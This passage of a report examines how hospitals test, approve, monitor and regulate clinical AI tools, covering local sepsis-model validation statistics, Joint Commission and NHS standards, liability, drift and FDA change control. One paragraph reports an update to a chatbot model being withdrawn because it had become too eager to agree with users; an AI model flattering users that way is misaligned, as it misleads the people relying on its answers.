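Next, the hospital reviews the vendor's evidence. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission (which accredits American hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), suggests asking how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, how and in which patient groups it checked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. When a hospital refuses a tool, the usual reason is that the vendor's answers were vague or its good results came from a very different kind of hospital.

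A tool's usefulness can depend on what information it uses. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* criticises sepsis predictions that depend on an antibiotic prescription, because a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection. Dozens of sepsis models are on the market, and hospitals have no easy way to compare the information each one uses.

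Hospitals next consider privacy and security. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises them to establish their legal authority to use the data before they deploy a tool. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a vendor that handles identifiable patient data on a hospital's behalf generally has to sign a business associate agreement. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a contract that lists the permitted uses of the data, forbids the vendor from re-identifying patients and gives the hospital a right to audit. The contract could also specify who may make money from the data.

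Sometimes a hospital delays a tool because its own systems aren't ready. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio held back software connecting Copilot and ChatGPT to its systems until it had finished security work on its shared files, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. This was a reasonable precaution, because if a hospital has given too many people access to a folder, an AI search tool makes it much easier for them to find the files in it.

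The hospital then tests the tool on its own patients, if it has the means. A report by the Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research found that 93% of health systems had deployed AI (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). Only 44% had a dedicated platform for testing tools before rollout (IHA, *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*).

Connecting a tool to the record software can take longer than testing it. The sepsis tool needs each blood result within minutes and must show its warning where nurses already look. Connecting an outside company's tool takes work from the hospital's IT staff and often from the record vendor, and either can delay it. This probably helps explain why hospitals with Epic's record software were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with other systems, and why hospitals that took models from their record vendor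 reported about 2.5 more uses.

Training is a smaller job, but it has to include night and temporary staff. Staff need to know what the tool misses and what to do if it warns about a patient who looks well. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists staff turnover as an obstacle, along with small compliance teams and little bargaining power over vendors.

A hospital should write down stopping rules before a pilot starts. IHI's *AI Governance* recommends explicit thresholds for deciding whether to go ahead. For the sepsis tool, the hospital might stop at once if a warning fails to reach the ward, stop after a month if fewer than one warning in ten is right, and expand after three months only if patients get antibiotics at least 30 minutes sooner. Without such rules, a pilot with middling results can run for years because nobody has a clear reason to end it.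 Mass General Brigham's chief technology officer told Becker's Hospital Review (*AI regrets?*) that he did not regret stopping pilots that lacked proper governance.

Finally, someone has to approve the tool. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more problems, but it may be unclear which of them can refuse a tool. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) recommends a council that can approve and retire tools, not just advise. Cost and liability are common reasons for refusal at this stage. A hospital may also not have a process for approving AI yet. Franciscan Health, a group of 12 hospitals, told Becker's that it was still working on its governance in 2025.

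Hospitals that test AI carefully may adopt it more slowly. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with strong local testing of predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Waiting also has a downside if the tool works. Baptist Health in Florida told Becker's that its mistake had been to move too slowly.

### What 45 cases out of 50 can show

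To test the sepsis tool, the hospital runs it in the background. Doctors who haven't seen its warnings then review the records and find 50 patients who had sepsis. The tool had flagged 45 of them, so its sensitivity is 90%. The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few cases and a result so close to 100%. Wilson's formula works better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

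Here p is 0.9, n is 50 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. This gives

(0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077 ≈ 0.79 to 0.96

The true sensitivity is therefore probably between 79% and 96%. If the vendor promised 95%, the test doesn't contradict it. But if the hospital has decided that it needs at least 85%, the test doesn't show that the tool is good enough. The same formula gives these intervals for some related results, all of them invented:

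| What the hospital counts | Result | 95% interval |
|--|--|--|
| All sepsis cases | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79% to 96% |
| Cases flagged before a doctor ordered antibiotics | 30 of 50 (60%) | 46% to 72% |
| Cases in patients over 80 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 60% to 98% |
| All cases at five similar hospitals | 225 of 250 (90%) | 86% to 93% |

The second row matters most to patients, but a hospital that counts only the total would overlook it. The third row shows why local tests for bias are so difficult. With only ten cases, a hospital can't tell whether the tool is excellent for patients over 80 or misses four in ten of them.

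A large hospital with 25 sepsis cases a week could collect 50 in two weeks. A small one with one case a week would need almost a year, and by then the vendor might have changed the model. To narrow the margin of error to about 3 percentage points, the small hospital would need around 400 cases, which would take nearly eight years.

A small hospital can still learn something useful from a few cases, because a short test is much better at exposing a bad tool than at confirming a good one. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has only about a 1 in 600 chance of catching five or fewer of the first ten cases, so a hospital that saw such a result could reject the tool without waiting for 40 more cases. It can also count false alarms within a week or two, since that doesn't require sepsis cases, and check that every blood result reaches the tool on time.

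A small hospital needs evidence from elsewhere to approve a tool. The best source would be a pooled test with similar hospitals that use the same record software. A large teaching hospital's results are less helpful because its patients and staffing differ. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) has asked the government for standard definitions and benchmarking tools, which would make results easier to combine. If no comparable hospital has tested the tool, a small hospital would do better to wait or choose a less risky use.

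### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their voluntary guidance on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should name someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI and keep the board informed. They should also tell patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate, and get consent where relevant.

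Reporting could help small hospitals most. The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to send confidential reports of AI safety events to an independent organisation. A hospital that sees one strange error can't tell whether it is a fluke, but the organisation could spot patterns across many sites and share them. However, reporting is voluntary, and a busy hospital has little to gain from it.

The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, minimum number of test cases or limit on false alarms. This is understandable in a document that covers everything from billing to diagnosis, but it leaves each hospital to set its own thresholds. In May 2026 CHAI added more detailed playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment and managing outside vendors.

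In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certificate for healthcare organisations. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, and the programme does not certify individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

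The Joint Commission's certificate should reassure patients that a hospital has a process for checking its tools. It doesn't show that any particular tool is accurate, and a vendor whose product is used at a certified hospital shouldn't advertise it as proof of accuracy. Large hospital groups that already have AI committees will find the certificate easiest to earn. It would be better evidence of safety if the Joint Commission published how many tools each certified hospital had tested, rejected and withdrawn.

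### What the NHS requires in England

England has compulsory safety standards for health IT, including record systems and decision support. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products. Both must assess the clinical risks. For the sepsis tool, the developer might identify missed cases as a hazard and describe how it reduced them. The hospital would then consider what could go wrong on its own wards, such as a warning appearing on a computer nobody is watching.

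NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a form that the manufacturer completes and the buyer reviews. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (how well the product exchanges data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. DTAC is not itself a legal requirement, but NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* calls it an essential activity.

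NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, revised in February 2026, sets out how hospitals should assess a tool. The new form has 25% fewer questions. Hospitals must not write their own versions but can ask for extra information. They should carry out the assessment even for a free trial, and record the product's version number. A suitable expert should review each part. For example, a clinical safety officer would examine the safety section, and a senior clinician, such as the chief clinical information officer, would be accountable for it.

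Passing DTAC doesn't establish that a product is good value or suits a buyer's needs, and NHS England tells buyers to judge both for themselves. DTAC also doesn't replace medical device rules or a local test of accuracy.

Researchers concluded that NHS organisations in England "are systematically failing to comply" with the safety standards, according to BMJ Group. Their study did not cover primary care or adult social care, and its data lacked the detail that interviews would have given. The researchers want a new safety system that includes centralised assessment. Centralised assessment would suit foundation models well, since dozens of hospitals may buy the same model and each currently has to assess it. But a central team couldn't see how a particular ward uses the tool, so hospitals would still have to do part of the assessment.

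NHS England is reviewing both standards. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. HTN reports that one question was whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. Exempting devices would remove some duplication for manufacturers, but hospitals should still do their own assessments, because device certification covers little of how a particular hospital will use the product.

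### What clinicians ask for

Doctors are not generally hostile to AI. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians who said they were aware of or using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 81% by early 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Adoption in US Hospitals*. In the association's results published in 2025, more than 80% said it was important for adoption to have a way to report problems, assurances about data privacy and integration with record software. Nearly half said stronger oversight would increase their trust more than any other regulatory step.

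Clinicians judge a tool's accuracy by whether its warnings tell them something they didn't know. A sepsis alert that arrives after the patient has started antibiotics may count as correct in the vendor's study, but a nurse will see it as an interruption. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether staff will use a tool.

Clinicians notice time saved more easily than errors prevented. A doctor who finishes the day's notes before going home knows that the tool helped, but may never learn that another tool prevented one misdiagnosis that month. Fit with existing work also affects whether clinicians use a tool. One that opens in a separate window and asks for a second password will lose users even if its advice is excellent.

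Clinicians also want to keep control of the decision and to have some protection if the tool is wrong. These wishes can conflict, because doctors who are free to overrule the tool will usually be blamed for doing so. If they must follow it, they will want the hospital or the maker to accept responsibility.

### Who is liable when advice is followed or ignored

Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary negligence law. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor must generally show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided, and that this caused harm. In England, courts apply the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) and consider whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Later judges added that the doctors' supporting opinion must be logical.

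Neither test gives doctors a defence just because software recommended the treatment. If a tool recommends ten times the normal dose of a drug and the doctor prescribes it, a court will probably find that a competent doctor would have noticed. The doctor has a better defence if the error was invisible, for example because the tool used another patient's blood result without showing the name.

Doctors also take a legal risk when they ignore a correct AI warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had also missed it. Real juries hear more evidence, but the result gives doctors a reason to worry about tools with many false alarms, because each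 dismissed alert leaves a record and a lawyer can pick out the one that was right. A short note explaining why the doctor disagreed would help, but doctors don't have time to write one for every alert.

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and, in many American states, for their own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A hospital that skipped local testing would find it hard to defend a claim if a simple test would have exposed the fault. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that the Joint Commission's certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice, and that hospitals without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. In England, NHS trusts usually cover negligence claims through a state-backed scheme, which protects individual staff from paying damages but not from professional discipline.

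Patients may also sue the maker. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval blocks many of them. Most authorised AI devices have 510(k) clearance, which gives their makers little protection from these claims. But American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under liability law, and sales contracts may limit what a hospital can recover from the vendor. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes liability for algorithms that change over time as unresolved. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software.

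Some states have started to set specific legal duties for using AI in care. A 2025 Texas statute allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. A hospital group that works in several states has to follow each state's rules, and the Federation of American Hospitals wants a single federal framework instead. Two bills in Congress included proposals to override state AI laws, but Congress removed the proposals (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*). For now, hospitals should plan for laws that differ by state.

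Clinicians currently bear too much of the risk. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for failing to notice an absurd dose, but the contract should make the vendor pay for faults that no single doctor could detect.

### Why note-writing and search tools spread first

Note-writing software avoids many of these obstacles. It usually needs no FDA authorisation, and the doctor who reads the draft was at the consultation and can correct it from memory. A hospital can try it with twenty volunteers and ask them a month later whether they want to keep it. Richwine and colleagues say it has spread because it is seen as less risky and depends less on well-structured data. The perception of lower risk is only partly right, because an invented diagnosis in a note can mislead the next doctor who reads it and wasn't at the consultation.

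Literature search tools such as OpenEvidence need even less from hospitals, because doctors can sign up on their own and ask questions without naming a patient or connecting the tool to hospital records.

A broad diagnostic tool usually has to pass every step. It may need authorisation, and the hospital has to collect confirmed cases to test it, because a mistake can kill a patient. Narrower diagnostic tools have been more widely adopted. More than half of hospitals use AI to help interpret images, although the survey that found this doesn't show how many scans they use it for.

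Whether a tool pays for itself also affects the decision to use it. Suppose a note-writing tool costs $3,000 a year for each doctor and saves enough time for one extra appointment a week at $100. Over 46 working weeks, the clinic earns an extra $4,600 per doctor, which is $1,600 more than the tool costs. The financial return from billing software is also easy to see. HIT Consultant cites a survey in which 37% of health systems, and 48% of large ones, used generative AI for billing and related work.

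A diagnostic tool often brings in no extra money. Medicare generally pays American hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, with no separate fee for most software. A hospital can still benefit financially from a sepsis tool if patients go home sooner, because it keeps the savings. But if a tool finds cancer earlier, the hospital pays for the tool while the insurer may get most of the savings years later. A few narrow products have their own billing codes, including software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

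The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, told the government that uncertain payment and an unclear return on investment are significant obstacles to adoption. It recommended a framework with several ways to pay for AI. A fee for every use would be the simplest, but it would reward hospitals for running the tool on patients who don't need it. Tying at least part of the payment to a result that patients care about, such as faster treatment, would be better, though small hospitals would have trouble measuring that result.

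### Chatbots that nobody approved

While a committee is still deciding, staff may already be using a general chatbot on their own phones. Hospitals call this shadow AI. A doctor who pastes an identifiable patient's notes into a consumer chatbot may break privacy law, because the hospital has no agreement with the company. The hospital also can't test the chatbot, train staff to use it or review its answers later.

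Chambers advises hospitals to look for unapproved use of AI and make an inventory of all their AI. Staff will be more honest if the inventory doesn't begin with threats of discipline. A simple ban is hard to enforce and leaves staff without a tool they evidently find useful. Mass General Brigham gives its staff secure access to language models, which its chief health information officer counts among its most useful applications of AI, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

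Secure access solves the privacy problem but doesn't make a chatbot's clinical advice reliable. A doctor can still ask an approved chatbot which drug to give, even though nobody has tested it for that purpose. The hospital should state which uses it has checked and review a sample of users' questions to see what they ask.

### Hospitals that build their own models

In the 2025 survey, 51% of hospitals with AI used at least one tool they had developed themselves, including 29% of those with generative AI. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing detailed instructions, and seldom training a new foundation model. Hospitals in a group were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models.

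Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued that these models should be regulated, but not through the process for commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

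There are practical reasons to let hospitals use models they build themselves without a full device application. A teaching hospital can test a model on the patients it will be used on, and its developers can fix it when a ward reports a problem. Requiring a full application for each model, and perhaps for each major revision, would stop many useful projects.

The main objection to a special regime for academic centres is that patients face the same risk whoever built the tool. UC San Diego, which has academic hospitals of its own, called for a unified approach to health AI, whether record vendors, AI companies or researchers develop it. It complained that record vendors can introduce tools with little oversight while start-ups have to go through the FDA. A special regime would add another such difference. It would also help the hospitals that already have the most expertise, but not a rural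 hospital that wants to adapt a model.

Another weakness of Gottlieb's plan is that hospitals would review their own models. A hospital that has spent two years and several million dollars on a model will find it hard to reject, especially if its own researchers hope to publish the results or start a company. The plan would be safer if people outside the hospital had to approve the test and see the results.

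In *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), UC Health asks for sandboxes, in which regulators relax some rules for supervised trials. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Certification would suit a model that treats patients by itself, but would be excessive for one that only reorders a hospital's waiting list.

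Under a limited exemption in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a hospital can make and use its own device without a CE mark if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients as well. The hospital can't transfer the device to another organisation. In England, a hospital that builds its own software must meet the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), and if it offers the software to other providers, even for free, it must supply the paperwork required of a manufacturer. The US could likewise limit an exemption to the hospital that built the model. A model that works well there may fail at another hospital, so any exemption should end when another hospital starts to use the model.

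## Monitoring the tool and managing changes after launch

Authorisation and local testing show how well a tool works at one moment. Its performance can change later, which is known as drift. This can happen when patients or medical practice change, users start to rely on the tool differently, or a supplier replaces the underlying model.

### How a tool changes in use

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from its Epic sepsis model because Covid-19 patients were setting off too many false ones, even though the software had not changed (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that daily alerts from the same model rose by 43% while the number of patients in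 hospital fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts were probably right, since the remaining patients were sicker, but staff had many more to answer.

Users' performance can also change after launch. In the 2025 study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A hospital that tracked only the software's accuracy would have missed this decline.

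The best evidence on supplier updates comes from outside medicine. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version added formatting marks around the code. The code was not necessarily worse, but software that expected the old format would have failed.

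In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its routine tests had looked good, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. No published report appears to link patient harm to a supplier's update to an authorised device, but few authorised devices contain foundation models.

### Ways to detect a change

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises three monitoring methods described in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper: repeating the premarket benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for signs of drift. The law already requires incident reports for devices. According to Innolitics, the agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

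Repeating a benchmark takes little work. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a fixed test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing its model without notice. Such a test would probably catch a large change by the next morning. The developer first has to measure how much the answers vary between runs of an unchanged model, or ordinary variation will trigger false alarms. But a fixed test can't detect a change in the patients, because its cases stay the same. It can also become outdated. If a new guideline recommends a different drug, a tool that still gives the old answer will keep its high score until somebody updates the answer key.

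Drift statistics compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts patients into groups and adds up the changes:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 45%. The index is

0.15 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.30) + (−0.15) × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.097

By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change, so this would not raise an alarm. It could still matter a great deal if the tool works poorly for older people. The software can calculate such statistics every day because nobody has to know the right answer for each patient. For the same reason, they can't show whether the tool has become less accurate. They also miss a change in guidelines, because the patients look the same as before.

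Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone notices the error and connects it with the software. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device. The devices very probably went wrong more often than that. The American Hospital Association points out in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the FDA's form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no fields for risks specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. These fields would help investigators, although a nurse filling in the form would rarely know what was in the training data.

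A second model can check every output, which clinicians can't do. Suppose a tool produces 20,000 outputs a month and 2% contain an error. If the second model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the sound outputs, it will flag 320 real errors and 588 false ones. Clinicians would then review 908 outputs containing 320 errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about 18. But they would not see the other 80 errors, which could all be of one kind that both models miss. The second model can also change, so if the number of flags doubles in a month, the hospital has to find out which of the two models caused the increase.

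### How many outputs clinicians need to review

Clinician review of a random sample is the most direct of these methods, because it estimates the error rate in actual use. Its main weakness is that the samples are usually small. Suppose a tool makes an error in 2% of its outputs and clinicians review 200 outputs a month. They should find on average

200 × 0.02 = 4 errors

The number will vary by chance, so the hospital needs an alarm level that it won't reach too often when nothing is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly k errors in n outputs is

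C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the error rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. Adding this up for 8 or more errors gives about 0.05, so an alarm set at 8 would sound falsely in about 5% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the reviewers should find 8 errors on average, but they will find fewer than 8 nearly half the time. The alarm therefore catches the doubling in only about 55% of months.

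Larger samples do much better. Each alarm level in the table gives a false alarm in about 5% of months.

| Outputs reviewed a month | Errors expected at 2% | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 3% | Chance if it doubles to 4% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 25% | 55% |
| 500 | 10 | 16 | 43% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 28 | 67% | 98% |

If a hospital checks 200 outputs a month, a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% has a 20% chance of going undetected for two months and a 9% chance for three. If the tool produces 20,000 outputs a month, each month of delay means 400 extra errors. A hospital can detect a slow rise sooner by adding up the results over several months instead of judging each month separately.

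Rare, severe errors are much harder to monitor this way. If a tool makes one severe error in every 1,000 outputs, a monthly sample of 200 will include one in less than a fifth of months, and a doubling of the rate would be very hard to detect. It makes more sense to choose some outputs deliberately, such as those for children or high-risk drugs, and to investigate every severe error separately. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error, but they will miss some, especially if they see only the output and not the patient's record.

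### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer usually wants to change the product. In the United States, a change to a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a new submission is needed and records its reasons. Small fixes generally need only internal documentation.

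A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes before making them. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans, the manufacturer describes each planned change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. For software that flags bleeding on head CT scans, the plan might allow retraining on scans from a new make of scanner if sensitivity stays above 90% on a separate set of scans. Under this plan, the manufacturer could release a new version with 92% sensitivity without another submission, but not one with 88%.

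| Change to the head CT software | Usual position |
|--|--|
| Retraining on scans from a new make of scanner | Can go in the plan |
| Adjusting the alert threshold within a stated range | Can go in the plan |
| Detecting a second disease | New submission |
| Giving results directly to patients | New submission |
| Moving to a supplier's new model after testing it | Possible, if the plan describes the change and tests closely enough |
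| A supplier's unannounced update | Doesn't fit |

An unannounced update doesn't fit a plan that requires the manufacturer to describe and test a change before releasing it. The new model reaches patients before the manufacturer has done either, and the manufacturer may not know what is different about it. The FDA's quality rules have a similar gap. They require a fresh check of the product after a design change, as Lenz explains, but a generative tool's performance can drift without a design change.

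The practical solution is for the manufacturer to control when the model changes, either by running its own copy or by staying on a fixed version until it has tested the replacement. According to Covington, the FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help. A contract should at least require advance notice, because nightly tests detect a change only after it has happened.

The industry group AdvaMed wants the FDA to use change control plans more widely, though even UpDoc's plan doesn't explicitly cover replacing the language model. Wider use would encourage manufacturers to improve their products, but plans could become so broad that the FDA approves changes nobody can yet describe. The agency is considering a range of controls for generative devices, from internal documentation to authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter. For a tool that diagnoses or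 treats, replacing the whole language model should face controls near the strict end of that range, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Less certainty before launch, more monitoring after it

The August discussion paper also raises the bigger question of whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after launch.

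Innolitics makes the strongest case for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch, although its clients would benefit from this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the version in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. This argument is particularly strong for general tools, because it is hard to predict what users will ask them. Delay can also harm patients if the tool would have helped them.

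The main argument against accepting less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards is that patients bear the extra uncertainty. Suppose the FDA accepts a test of 300 cases instead of 3,000, and the tool makes a severe error in one case out of 200. The larger test would find about 15 such errors, while the smaller one would have a 22% chance of finding none. If the tool then advises 10,000 patients a month, it will make a severe error for about 50 of them. A monthly review of 200 outputs would contain one of these errors on average, and none in more than a third of months. The manufacturer could review thousands of outputs, but it would then be doing the testing it had skipped before launch, on patients who had not agreed to take part in a study.

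Incident reports are too incomplete to make up the difference. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may also end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" about problems with their products.

A similar arrangement for drugs has a mixed record. Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows some drugs onto the market on early evidence, and the manufacturer must confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 were behind schedule. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has previously suggested using data collected after launch to fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this.

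The trade is reasonable for tools whose errors do limited harm and are noticed quickly, such as software that suggests a cream for a rash. It is a bad one for a tool that starts stroke treatment, where one error can be fatal and a poor outcome may be blamed on the stroke itself. For tools between these extremes, the FDA could limit the number of patients until the manufacturer has reviewed enough cases, much as the UK's proposed staged authorisation would. Before the product goes on sale, the agency should also set the error rate at which sales must stop. Stopping sales would require clear legal powers, which the FDA may not have.

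### Who pays and who is able to monitor

The FDA's paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and payers, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 members, broadly agrees. It wrote to the FDA on 1 December 2025 that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", arguing that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they can't see. The association wants standards that specify performance measures for vendors, the results that should trigger a closer look, and what vendors must tell users.

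Eight months before the FDA's paper, the letter also proposed its own trade, in which a detailed monitoring plan could allow a manufacturer to file fewer 510(k) applications to add new uses to a device. Manufacturers generally have to file several, and the association says they often pass the fees on to hospitals in higher prices. They would probably pass on the cost of monitoring too, so hospitals may end up paying for it whether they or the manufacturers do it.

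RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device companies prefer the FDA's existing quality requirements. Under those requirements, manufacturers must investigate complaints, but a complaint system is of little use for errors that nobody notices.

Few hospitals could do the monitoring alone. If a clinician needs three minutes to check an output, reviewing 200 outputs a month for each of a typical hospital's nine AI tasks would take

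9 × 200 × 3 = 5,400 minutes, or 90 hours

That is more than half of a full-time job, and the samples would still miss a doubling of the error rate in nearly half of months. Reviewing 1,000 outputs for each task would take 450 hours, or almost three full-time jobs. In 2024, many independent hospitals had never tested most of their predictive models. In its letter, the association says that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients may lack the staff for ongoing checks, and that this has kept many of them from introducing AI. The association asks federal agencies to consider training, technical help and grants.

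Manufacturers are better placed to do the statistical analysis because they can combine data from many sites. If 20 hospitals each spend two and a half hours a month reviewing 50 outputs, the manufacturer has a monthly sample of 1,000. But a combined sample can hide a fault at one site, so each hospital still needs to watch for sudden changes in its own alerts and report errors. Hospitals also hold the records that show what happened to the patient. Manufacturers have an incentive not to look hard for faults, so an independent organisation should check some of the same outputs.

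The association weakens its own case by asking the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools that device law doesn't cover from monitoring standards. It says that hospitals may need such tools for only six months, and that extra requirements would delay them. But these tools reach doctors without any outside review. If vendors don't have to monitor them either, hospitals will have to, including those that the association says can't afford it.
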